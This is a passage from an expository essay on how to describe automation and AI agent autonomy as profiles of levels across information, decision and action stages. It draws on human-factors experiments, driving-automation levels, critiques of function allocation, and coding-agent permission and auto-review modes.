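The experiments therefore support separating decision selection from the information stages in a profile, but they give much less support for using four entries. The meta-analysis does not report separate averages for acquiring and analysing information, or for choosing an action and carrying it out. A profile with one entry for information and another for decisions and actions would capture the main difference the experiments found. The case for splitting each entry in two depends more on design, such as whether an operator can still see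 the raw data or can stop an action after the machine has chosen it.

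## How do levels change while a system is running?

A designer who has set a ceiling for each stage can let the level in use vary up to that ceiling as the workload changes. An air traffic controller may have four aircraft on her screen at dawn and fifteen by nine o'clock, and the help she needs at nine could leave her with too little to do at dawn. A tool with a ceiling of 4 for decision selection could stay off in light traffic and recommend solutions in heavy traffic.

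Automation is adaptive if the system changes its own level during use, and adaptable if the user makes the change. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses "flexible autonomy" for both. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and helped operators understand what the automation was doing. It also seemed to help them notice and recover from failures, though there was less research on this.

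### What triggers a change

An adaptive system changes level when a condition, called a trigger, is met. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) lists several kinds. One is a critical event, such as a malfunction or, in the F-16's ground-collision system, a predicted crash. Others are a drop in the person's measured performance and signs of high workload in their brain activity or heart rate. A system can also change levels to keep the person and the machine working together in the way a model specifies.

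A system that reacts only to events gives the same help to a controller who is coping well and to one who is overwhelmed. Measuring performance shows who is struggling, but only after mistakes have begun. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, adds that good performance can hide how much effort it takes, which is a reason to measure physiology as well.

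Physiological triggers have had some success. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* describes air traffic control studies in which people performed better when automation responded to their brain signals than in the other conditions. But Vogl warns that the same reading may come from workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a faulty sensor signal. Even a correct reading does not mean that more automation would help, since a pilot who is working hard on an emergency may be managing well. Vogl treats doing nothing as a legitimate response to a signal, and cites a comparison in which heart-rate triggers caused more changes than performance triggers, with benefits that varied by task.

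People perform reasonably well when their workload is moderate and much worse when it is too high or too low, according to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*. A system that adds help when people are busy should therefore also hand work back when they are not.

### What changes

Researchers have mostly studied systems that move functions between a person and a machine. In *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) point out that a system can also change the timing of tasks, the way it communicates and the information it shows. Only some of these changes affect an autonomy profile. If a cockpit display hides all but the essential alerts during an engine fire, the level of information acquisition rises because the display is now filtering them. Replacing a flashing light with a sound doesn't change any level, although the pilot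 will notice the difference.

### Who makes the change

Designers can automate the decision to change levels to different degrees. Software can leave the change to the user, suggest it and wait for agreement, or impose it. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) compared suggesting changes with imposing them. Forty people new to the task directed simulated air traffic while monitoring a gauge, and the software used their performance on the gauge to determine when they needed help. Most had automation at one of the four stages, and a control group had none.

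While the automation was on, participants did better at the main task if the software had suggested the change than if it had imposed it. Clamann had expected answering suggestions to interfere when the automation covered analysis or decisions, but found no sign of this. The comparison may favour suggestions because participants could turn down help that came at a bad moment.

A system may also start a change that the user can still overrule. Muslim and Itoh (2018), in *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems*, describe two ways to stop a driver from changing lanes into another car. One system makes the steering wheel harder to turn, but the driver can push through the resistance. The other briefly overrides the driver's steering. Overriding the driver was better for safety, but drivers accepted the stiffer wheel more readily. Both systems act without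 first getting the driver's approval, so a description that recorded only who starts the change would not distinguish them.

The case for adaptive automation is strongest when the user cannot manage both the task and the automation. A controller who badly needs help has little time to ask for it, and the unconscious F-16 pilot could not have asked. With adaptable automation, the user changes the level herself, so she knows it has changed and the software does not have to infer her state of mind.

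In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue for adaptable automation based on the way people delegate to one another. A supervisor can hand over a whole job, or keep parts of it and give instructions for the rest. To delegate this way, the supervisor and the machine need a shared model that divides each task into smaller ones. Miller and Parasuraman compare their design to a sports team's playbook, in which a short call starts a sequence that every player knows. They built a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions. An operator of such a system might request a survey of a stretch of coast and let the software choose the route, or draw the route herself and let the software choose only the timing.

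On this view, a level of automation is a pattern of roles and permissions across tasks. The operator sets it as part of an order, so she does not have to adjust each stage separately. But during an emergency, giving even a brief order takes her attention away from the problem.

### Changing one stage at a time

Kaber and colleagues tested whether the effect of adaptive automation depends on which stage is automated. They gave 40 students two tasks at once. In the main task, aircraft moved towards the centre of a radar screen, and participants had to find each one and clear it to land before it arrived or collided with another. They could see only a small part of the screen at a time, through a movable window, and each clearance took two clicks. The other task was to watch a gauge and correct the pointer whenever it left the safe zone.

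Eight participants did the main task manually throughout. The other 32 were in four groups of eight, and in each group automation at one stage switched on and off.

| Stage | What the automation did |
|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Moved the window around the screen and could lock on to an aircraft |
| Information analysis | Listed every aircraft with its speed, distance and risk of collision |
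| Decision selection | Listed the aircraft in order of priority |
| Action implementation | Issued the clearance without a second click, and showed how many aircraft were at each step |

The automation switched on and off according to each participant's performance on the gauge. During training, the researchers measured each participant's average score and its standard deviation, which shows how much the score varied. The automation came on when the score fell more than one standard deviation below the average and went off when it reached one standard deviation above. For a participant with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points, it would come on below 70% and go off at 90%. Between those scores, the automation stayed as it was, which kept small fluctuations from switching it constantly. Changes took effect only at the end of a full minute, and participants had no warning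 of them.

Each participant did two 20-minute trials, and the automation was on 26% of the time on average. While it was on, the action group cleared the largest share of aircraft, although the difference was only marginally significant (p < .1). In the second trial, this group also did significantly better during its manual minutes than the group that always worked manually. Gauge scores during automation were higher in the acquisition and action groups than in the analysis group. Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt better to changes in the automation of sensing and acting than to changes in the automation of analysing and deciding.

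The design weakens that conclusion. To balance workload, the researchers showed five aircraft at a time to the acquisition and action groups but six to the analysis and decision groups, and it is easier to clear a large share of five aircraft than of six. The action group also had a status display, so its advantage may have come partly from better information. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the adaptive groups and the manual group, although the switching was meant to reduce workload.

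The analysis group did worse on the gauge with the automation on than with it off, probably because the list of aircraft took up their attention. The switching rule relied on automation freeing people to watch the gauge, so once the list appeared, a participant's score was unlikely to rise far enough to remove it. A trigger that relieves people at one stage can keep them overloaded at another, so each stage may need its own trigger.

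### How much automation, and for how long

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, had participants do a control task alongside a monitoring task. They varied the control task's level of automation (low, intermediate or high) and the share of time it was automated (20, 40 or 60%). The control task was manual the rest of the time.

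Performance in the control task and situation awareness depended mainly on the level of automation. Low automation gave the best performance and intermediate automation the best awareness, but the better awareness did not bring better performance or lower workload. Perceived workload and performance in the monitoring task depended mainly on the share of time the automation was on, and people did the monitoring task better when it was on for longer. The benefits of level and share of time did not simply add up, because low automation did best overall but not when it was on for 60% of the time, which was otherwise the best share for performance.

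A record of the levels a system can reach would therefore leave out much of what determines workload. Two systems with the same levels may create very different workloads if one spends an hour at its highest level and the other spends a minute there.

### The costs of switching

People can be surprised when a machine changes level by itself. Kaber and colleagues suggest that when automation turns on and off without notice, an operator may mistake this for unreliability. Muslim and Itoh warn that drivers may come to distrust a car that acts against their intentions, even if its assessment of the danger is correct.

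Changing levels can also confuse operators about the current mode, which determines what the machine will do next. Suppose a tool has been sending clearances to pilots by itself and then drops back to recommending them. A controller who misses the change will expect the tool to send the next clearance, but the tool will only recommend it, and the aircraft will receive nothing. This confusion is harder to avoid when each stage has its own level, because four stages with two possible levels each give 16 combinations to keep track of.

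Switching levels also creates work. Feigh and colleagues distinguish doing a task from being responsible for its outcome. A person who remains responsible after a machine takes over a task has to monitor the machine and coordinate with it. Vogl notes that needless changes add to this monitoring, but a system that is too reluctant to change may miss the chance to prevent a problem.

Adaptive systems can avoid some of these problems by following the etiquette of a human crew, and O'Hara and Higgins found that they work better when they do. For example, a considerate crew member would say that she was taking over, and would not do it while a colleague was in the middle of a radio call.

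### How users change an agent's freedom

Coding agents are largely adaptable, because users choose how much an agent may do without asking. When Anthropic published its usage study in February 2026, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

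Interruptions also became more common with experience. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it. The two trends are compatible because a user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while one who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. On the 0 to 4 scale, action implementation has moved from 2 (the agent acts after approval) to 3 (it acts and reports), but the change in level would not show that the user now supervises by interrupting instead of approving each action.

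Experience may not be the only cause. Anthropic notes that the default settings push new users towards approving each action, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The figures on experience also cover only people who signed up since mid-September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by mid-February, a user had to average about five a day, and users that active may have trusted the agent more from the start.

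Users who know the subject also tend to give the agent more freedom. In its June 2026 study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that a typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, and one from an expert led to about 12. "Expert" here means someone who knows the task, regardless of how much they have used the agent.

The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. In the February study, it did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses work like an adaptive trigger based on the model's uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

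#### The move to automatic review

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several of its subscription plans. In this mode, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews each action in place of the user (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users had been approving 97% of the requests to carry out individual actions, but they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented. Most of the actions were probably routine, so the high approval rate does not necessarily indicate carelessness. Still, the gap suggests that users exercise much more control over decision selection than over action implementation. This is a good reason to give the two stages separate entries.

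Anthropic also tested how carefully people read the requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has an interest in its product's success. But the decline matches the accounts of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when short of time.

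Auto mode also has an adaptive trigger. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress. This trigger responds to the agent's behaviour, whereas those in the human-factors experiments mostly responded to the person's workload, so it may return control to a user who has been doing something else for an hour. The testers had been approving requests all along, so their results do not show how well such a user would judge the next request. This user may be fresher than the testers were but may also know less about what the agent has been doing.

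### What a profile has to record

When levels can change while a system is running, a list of four numbers describes the system only at one moment. For each stage, a profile should also give the highest level allowed, what triggers a change and who may make it. The table shows a possible profile for a hypothetical coding agent, again on the 0 to 4 scale.

| Stage | Ceiling | Current level | Trigger | Who may change the level |
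|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 4 | 4 | The agent needs a file outside the project, which lowers the level to 2 | The software or the user |
| Information analysis | 3 | 3 | None | Nobody during a session |
| Decision selection | 3 | 2 | The user stops asking to approve plans, which raises the level to 3 | The user |
| Action implementation | 3 | 3 | Three blocked commands in a row, which lower the level to 2 | The software or the user |

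The current levels are 4, 3, 2 and 3. Another agent could have the same four levels but no trigger that lowers them, so it would keep running commands when this one would stop and ask. The extra columns turn four entries into 16, which is a lot to read.

The entry for the current level should also state how long that level lasts. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, another coding agent, distinguish between approving an action once and approving it for the session or longer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not suit a later context. A user who lets an agent delete files while it tidies a test folder may not want that permission to still apply when the agent reaches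 her records.

Ceilings can also change. In auto mode, the classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code to an outside site, but this limit applies only within auto mode because the user can switch to another mode or run the command herself. Administrators can set a default mode for their whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Anthropic raised the starting level for many users when it changed the default, although nothing in their sessions triggered the change. Some of the people who may change a level are therefore not present when the agent is running, and a profile that named only the user and the software would leave them out.

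## When can a profile be reduced to one level?

A single level is quicker to read than a list of four, so it is the better description if it loses nothing that matters. Whether it does depends on which profiles are in use. If one profile in every pair is clearly more automated than the other, we can number the profiles in order and use the numbers. Otherwise, someone has to decide which of two very different profiles counts as higher.

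### Ranking two profiles

The 2014 meta-analysis counted higher levels and later stages each as more automation, all else equal. It derived from these two rules that a system with both higher levels and more automated stages also has more automation.

These rules cannot rank a high level at an early stage against a low level at a later one. Suppose a hospital monitor selects every reading a nurse sees, while a dosing program suggests a dose only when she asks. The monitor has the higher level, but the dosing program works at the later stage. The 2014 team thought that ranking such a pair would require measuring stages and levels on a scale with known distances between steps, and they had no confidence that anyone could do this. None of the 18 experiments included such a pair, so they don't show which system would leave the nurse worse prepared for a failure.

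Dominance is a simpler test that treats no stage as more important than another. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at at least one. A coding agent with the profile 4, 3, 2, 3 dominates one with 4, 3, 2, 2. But a machine that only carries out actions does not dominate one that only gathers information, although the 2014 rules would rank the first higher if both had the same level.

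Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C, and two profiles can never dominate each other. The order is partial because it leaves some pairs unranked. A single scale is a total order, which ranks every pair of different levels.

### Two agents with the same average

Two hypothetical agents are rated on the 0 to 4 scale. One helps a scientist review research papers, and the other deploys new versions of a company's software.

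| Stage | Research assistant | Deployment bot |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 4: picks papers without listing those it left out | 1: fetches test results when asked |
| Information analysis | 4: judges which findings are sound without showing how | 1: explains a test result when asked |
| Decision selection | 1: suggests a next step when asked | 3: chooses which version to install and tells the team |
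| Action implementation | 0: leaves all the work to the scientist | 4: installs the version without reporting it |

Neither profile dominates the other, since the assistant is higher at the two information stages and the bot is higher at the other two. The 2014 rules do not rank them either. Both agents have a 4, and the bot's is at a later stage, which favours the bot. But the rules cannot compare the assistant's other 4, which is at an early stage, with the bot's 3 for decisions.

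Both profiles average 2.25, yet the agents can do different kinds of harm. The assistant may leave out an important paper, and the scientist may then plan a worthless experiment, though she has time to check other sources first. The bot may take a working service offline before anyone has read its message. The assistant would be safer if it listed the papers it rejected, but the bot needs someone to approve its choices or a quick way to undo them.

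### How many pairs can dominance rank?

With L levels at each of four stages, there are L⁴ possible profiles, or 625 on the 0 to 4 scale. At any one stage, two profiles can have 25 combinations of levels, and the second profile is at least as high as the first in 15 of them, or L(L + 1)/2 in general. Because the stages vary independently, there are 15⁴, or 50,625, ways for the second profile to be at least as high at all four. The two profiles are identical in 625 of these, which leaves 50,000 pairs in which one dominates the other.

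There are 625 × 624 / 2, or 195,000, pairs of different profiles in total, so dominance ranks about 26% of them. For any number of levels, the share is

2[(L(L + 1)/2)⁴ − L⁴] / [L⁴(L⁴ − 1)]

The last column of the table gives the share for a shorter profile with two entries, one for information and one for decisions and actions. The experiments support this division best.

| Levels per stage | Possible four-stage profiles | Pairs ranked, four entries | Pairs ranked, two entries |
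|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 54% | 83% |
| 3 | 81 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 5 | 625 | 26% | 67% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 18% | 59% |

A finer scale makes profiles harder to rank. With a very fine scale, two profiles would almost never tie at a stage. If each were equally likely to be higher at any stage, independently of the other stages, one profile would be higher at all four about one time in eight.

The table counts every possible profile once, but designers may build only a few of them, so the share of real systems that dominance can rank could be much higher or lower.

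### What each summary loses

Reducing every profile to a single number requires a rule for the pairs that dominance leaves unranked. The table shows the results of applying several such rules to the two agents. The weighted sums use weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with the largest weight on either the last stage or the first.

| Rule | Research assistant | Deployment bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 |
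| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted sum favouring later stages | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Weighted sum favouring earlier stages | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Decision selection alone | 1 | 3 |

The average doesn't show which stages are high. On the 0 to 4 scale, 80 profiles average 2.25. Averaging also treats all steps on the scale as equal, although going from 2 to 3 removes the user's approval and going from 3 to 4 removes only the report. If the last step counts double (levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5), the assistant has the higher average, 2.75 to the bot's 2.5. If the first step counts double instead (0, 2, 3, 4 and 5), the bot has the higher average, 3.25 to 3. Neither change affects dominance, which depends only on the order of the levels.

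An average can also hide a violated limit. Suppose a company sets ceilings of 4, 3, 2 and 2 for the four stages, an average of 2.75. Both agents average less than that, but the assistant exceeds the ceiling for analysis, and the bot exceeds the ceilings for decisions and actions. Comparing each stage's level with its own ceiling finds all three violations without weighting the stages.

The maximum is useful for flagging agents, for example if a company wants to review every agent that does anything without reporting it. It is a poor way to rank agents, because 369 of the 625 profiles have a maximum of 4. An agent that only reads files, without reporting it, gets the same score as one that works alone at every stage.

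With a weighted sum, a designer can give more weight to the stages she worries about most, but the weights then determine the result, as the table shows. They also determine how much a change in one stage offsets a change in another. If the weight is 0.1 for information acquisition and 0.4 for action implementation, raising action by one level offsets lowering acquisition by four. An agent that stopped asking for approval of its actions would keep the same score if its user took over all the information gathering.

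Exchange rates of this kind are easy to overlook. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines income, schooling and life expectancy, so it implicitly puts a monetary value on an extra year of life, as Ravallion points out in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he found that a new version of the index had greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not realise this.

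A weighted sum also cannot represent interactions between stages. Automatic execution is less worrying when a person chose the action than when the machine did, but a fixed weight adds the same amount to the score in both cases.

The 2007 ALFUS framework from NIST, the US standards institute, rates uncrewed vehicles and other robots on the complexity of their mission, the complexity of their environment and their independence from people. Each rating is a weighted average of more detailed measures. NIST allowed for averaging the three ratings into one index but warned that the index would probably be too simple to convey what a robot can do.

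Using only the decision stage's level avoids the need for weights and separates the two agents sensibly. The experiments also give it some support, since the greatest harm seemed to come from automating decisions. But it would miss a user's choice to stop approving an agent's commands while still approving its plans. NIST similarly objects to judging autonomy only by how little a machine needs people, because a washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle, but that does not make it highly autonomous.

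One number can hold all four entries if we write the levels as digits, starting with action implementation. The assistant becomes 0144 and the bot 4311. These codes put all 625 profiles in order, and a profile always has a higher code than any profile it dominates. But any difference in the action level outweighs all differences in the other three. An agent that only helps to carry out actions on request (1000) ranks above one that gathers information, interprets it and makes decisions without telling anyone (0444). To learn anything besides this ranking from the code, a reader has to read it digit by digit, which amounts to reading the profile.

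### When one level is enough

One level is enough when the profiles in use form a chain, meaning that for any two of them, one dominates the other. Suppose a coding agent has only three settings, with profiles (4, 3, 2, 2), (4, 3, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 3, 3). A user who knows that the agent is on setting 2 can look up its whole profile. Because each setting dominates the one before it, she also knows that setting 3 gives the agent more freedom without reducing it at any stage.

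If each number on a single scale stands for one profile, and a higher number always means a profile that dominates the lower ones, the scale can cover at most 17 of the 625 profiles possible with four stages rated 0 to 4. The longest chain of such profiles starts with 0 at every stage and raises one stage by one level at a time until all four reach 4.

Some systems may form a chain because of how engineers build them. The 2014 team noted that systems that automate a later stage usually automate the earlier ones too. This makes a chain more likely but does not guarantee one, because the profiles 4, 0, 0, 0 and 3, 3, 0, 0 both fit the pattern and neither dominates the other. The deployment bot does not fit the pattern, since people do most of the work at its early stages.

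### How the driving levels form a chain

The best-known single scale of automation is the one for cars in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016. A system's level depends on whether it controls steering, speed, or both, whether it also watches the road and responds to events there, whether it also takes over when normal operation fails, and whether it is limited to certain conditions. The table organizes these criteria by level.

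| Level | Who controls steering and speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who takes over if normal operation fails | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System controls one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A user who is ready to drive | Limited conditions |
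| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

From level 1 upwards, each level differs from the one below in only one answer, which changes towards more automation, so the levels form a chain. Control of steering and speed has three possible answers and each of the other columns has two, which makes 24 combinations. If level 0 counts as limited, SAE's six levels form the longest possible chain through these combinations. The other 18 combinations have no level.

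SAE keeps its levels in a single order partly by excluding some systems. A collision warning helps the driver watch the road but does not steer or brake, so it would not fit between any two levels. The standard excludes warnings and systems that act only for a moment, such as automatic emergency braking. It also treats each level's requirements as minimums. Some level 2 cars can brake to a stop if the driver no longer seems to be supervising, which is part of what a higher level requires, but they remain at level 2.

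Even among the systems it covers, the scale gives the same level to different profiles. One level 1 parking aid steers while the driver controls the speed. Adaptive cruise control, also level 1, controls the speed while the driver steers. If steering and speed have separate entries, neither system's profile dominates the other's.

Where a system works and what it does are separate dimensions, which SAE International says it collapsed into one set of levels "for simplicity". An accurate description of a feature at levels 1 to 4 therefore has to give both its level and its operating conditions. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades. A level 3 system that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, but it has a lower number because a person must be ready to take over. Neither system ranks higher on both dimensions, because the shuttle doesn't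 need a person ready to take over but the car can drive in more conditions.

SAE International calls its levels nominal, meaning that they name categories without ranking them by merit or sophistication. It also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. The shuttle shows why the levels shouldn't be read as a ranking of sophistication. But they are ordered, because each step up gives the system more of the driving or fewer limits on where it can drive.

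*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often read a higher level as better. For example, some manufacturers advertise "L2+" systems, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel but still require them to supervise. The plus sign suggests that the car is close to level 3. Kim and colleagues recommend describing what the system can do, and where, separately from what the person must do. Their main evidence is a three-hour workshop with seven experts, which cannot show how common such misreadings are. However, the standard itself supports separating operating conditions from roles.

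Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels to AI agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Their scale runs from no autonomy through restricted autonomy (the agent can do one automated task) and partial autonomy (a range of tasks) to full autonomy (all tasks without oversight). The scale combines how many tasks an agent can do with how much oversight it needs. If agents that can do more tasks also need less oversight, one level can describe both. But an agent that does a single task with no oversight and one that does many tasks under close supervision are as hard to rank as the shuttle and the car.

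## Does dividing work between human and machine describe autonomy at all?

Replacing one level with four helps only if a level measures something worth knowing. Some critics doubt this because a level describes how a person and a machine divide a task, and they think success depends more on how well the two work together. If they are right, a profile has the same flaw at every stage.

Function allocation is the division of a task's functions between people and machines. An early method came from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, that compared the strengths of people and machines. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts that this approach became known as the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Automation levels refine the method by letting a person and a machine share a function, but they still start from the question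 of who does what.

### Working on the same step

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, in *Tomorrow's Human-Machine Design Tools* (2017), argue that most intermediate levels are joint activity, in which each party depends on the other. Nearly every level between the ends of the ten-point scale involves some exchange, such as a list of options, an approval or a report. A designer who knows the level still knows little about what that exchange has to contain.

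Their alternative, coactive design, focuses on whether the person and the machine can each observe what matters about the other's work, predict the other's next actions, and direct (that is, influence) them. To find out what this requires, a designer does an interdependence analysis. She breaks the task into small parts and works out who can do each part, how reliably, and whether the other party could help. Where help is possible, she works out what each party would need to observe, predict and direct.

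The 2017 paper applies this analysis to a robot planning its footsteps. Suppose such a robot has to cross a pile of rubble. It proposes a series of steps and walks once its operator approves, which is level 5. The robot is good at keeping its balance but sometimes mistakes a loose slab for solid ground. The operator could not calculate how to balance the robot, but she can often recognise a loose slab on camera. The table shows what she would need to help.

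| Part of the task | How the operator could help | What she needs to see or predict | What she needs to be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the ground | Notice an area the sensors missed | The camera picture and any gaps in the scan | Where the robot looks |
| Judging the ground | Recognise a loose slab | Which areas the robot treats as solid | The robot's judgement of one area |
| Choosing the steps | Spot a risky step | Every planned step, before the robot moves | One step, without rejecting the rest |
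| Walking | Notice a slab starting to move | Which step comes next, and when | Whether the robot continues or stops |

A level 5 robot might meet all of these needs or almost none. One robot might show only its destination and a button marked "go", so the operator has to accept or reject the whole walk. Another might draw each footprint on the camera picture and let her drag one off the slab. Both robots could have the same profile, but only the second lets her correct the mistake. The software also needs information from her and has to warn her if she drags a footprint out of reach.

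The ten-point scale has no level for editing a proposal. A defender of levels could add one, but marking a loose slab, moving a footprint and stopping the robot are different kinds of help with no obvious order, so a scale that included them all would turn into a list.

The criticism also applies when the level can change during use. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that adaptive automation and several related methods all rely on levels to judge machines and divide tasks. The footstep example supports them insofar as it shows a level leaving out information an operator needs. Researchers would have to compare robots designed in each way to show that coactive design also produces safer ones.

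### How automation changes the work

Function allocation treats a task as a fixed set of functions that a designer can move from a person to a machine. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject this substitution. They argue that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Even a detailed count of who does what cannot capture these changes. Dekker and Woods prefer to ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

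The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), from a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes how plans for 20 military drone patrols grew into a demand for 85, around the clock. The job also grew from reconnaissance and finding targets to continuous sensor coverage of whole areas. Demand exceeded what the designers had planned for, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one patrol. A designer who had only considered which of the pilot's functions to automate could easily have missed these changes. The wars in progress also drove up demand, so automation was not the only cause.

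Parasuraman and colleagues' procedure checks how a proposed level of automation would affect the operator, so they did not assume that machines simply substitute for people. But those checks would not reveal that commanders were going to order four times as many patrols.

The Defense Science Board reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Defense Department had funded and found them of little help to designers. It thought the levels drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It also objected to the implication that a vehicle could work at one level for a whole mission, since a vehicle performs several functions at once and may need a person for only some of them. Some developers had treated each higher level as a milestone, which in the board's view led to brittle designs that needed extra staff when conditions changed.

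The board recommended abandoning levels, but under its replacement framework designers still allocate each cognitive function to the human or the computer. The allocation may vary between phases of a mission, and between the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander. Designers must also weigh trade-offs, such as between software that finds the best plan for expected conditions and software that copes with surprises. The board's case therefore supports something like a profile over a single level, whereas Dekker and Woods's argument counts against both. The board's framework also shows that "the human" may be several people. For example, a drone that chooses its own route may leave its operator with little say while following its commander's orders exactly.

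### Automation and control as separate scales

On both the ten-point scale and the 0 to 4 scale, the person has less control as the machine does more. Shneiderman (2020) argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that this trade-off is unnecessary, and puts automation and human control on separate axes.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | The usual goal for complex, poorly understood tasks |
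| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high automation and high human control in most complex work. He cites surgical robots, which improve surgeons' control by helping them make more precise incisions. He accepts that an airbag has to act before anyone could intervene, and that people enjoy mastering some activities for themselves. He also warns against too much automation or too much human control. An example of excessive automation is MCAS, a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes. MCAS relied on one sensor, the manual did not mention the system, and pilots had no training in overriding it. To prevent excessive human control, aircraft have a lock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground.

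A four-stage profile can express some of what Shneiderman wants. If the surgeon decides where to cut and the robot makes the cut, decision selection has a low level of automation and action implementation has a high one. His claim that full automation is still the underlying goal of the four stages is hard to reconcile with the 2000 paper, which capped automation at level 4 for risky decisions in air traffic control.

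MCAS is harder to describe with levels. The pilots' control depended on knowing that the system existed and how to turn it off. Levels 7 to 9 specify when a computer reports what it has done, but no level specifies whether the pilots know either of these things.

Unlike Johnson and colleagues, Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates or "co-active partners". He wants them to support human activity, with people clearly responsible. But an operator who can see and move the robot's planned footprints has much of what each side asks for, whether she thinks of the robot as a partner or a tool.

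### The 2018 debate

Kaber, one of the researchers behind the adaptive air traffic experiment, wrote the opening article for a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on models of human-automation interaction. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that he acknowledged several criticisms of levels of automation, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome.

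In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), Kaber aims to improve levels of automation by adding detail. He says designers need descriptions of how people respond to each level, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. Using the driving levels as an example, he describes what each allocation of functions would mean for the driver's performance, workload and awareness.

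Jamieson and Skraaning, whose nuclear experiments had not shown the predicted trade-offs, doubted that more detail would help. They quote Price's 1985 warning that function allocation would need large amounts of data on human performance, which did not exist and "probably never will". They suspect that the concept itself is faulty. They also point to questions that research on levels had not helped them answer when planning highly automated nuclear plants, such as whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should communicate with an agent privately or everyone should hear the exchange.

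Their criticism extends to separate levels for each stage. They warn that researchers who add more scales, and let the levels vary with circumstances, may end up describing unique cases and be unable to make general predictions. This is a good reason not to expect a profile to predict performance. The criticism matters less to someone who wants to know what one system is allowed to do, because she only needs a description of that system.

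Wickens, who helped develop the four-stage model, defended it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argues that both simplifying and elaborating the model of degree of automation can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. As Kaber summarises the argument, the model must account for points where people's responses to automation change abruptly. The boundary between analysis and decision selection, if real, would be one such point.

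Endsley, who had worked with Kaber on levels of automation, considered them useful but wanted a model that covered more. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) starts from what she calls the automation conundrum, in which operators become less aware of the situation and less able to take over as automation becomes more extensive and reliable. Her model treats levels as one design choice, alongside adaptive automation and how detailed a person's control of the machine is. It also covers the interface, monitoring and trust. An autonomy profile would describe only part of what the model covers.

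Miller, who had earlier proposed the playbook for delegating to automation, thought levels could reveal some causes of good or bad performance. But according to Kaber, Miller also thought that dividing a complex interaction into discrete levels loses details a designer needs. People and machines need a shared understanding of the task to negotiate who will do what.

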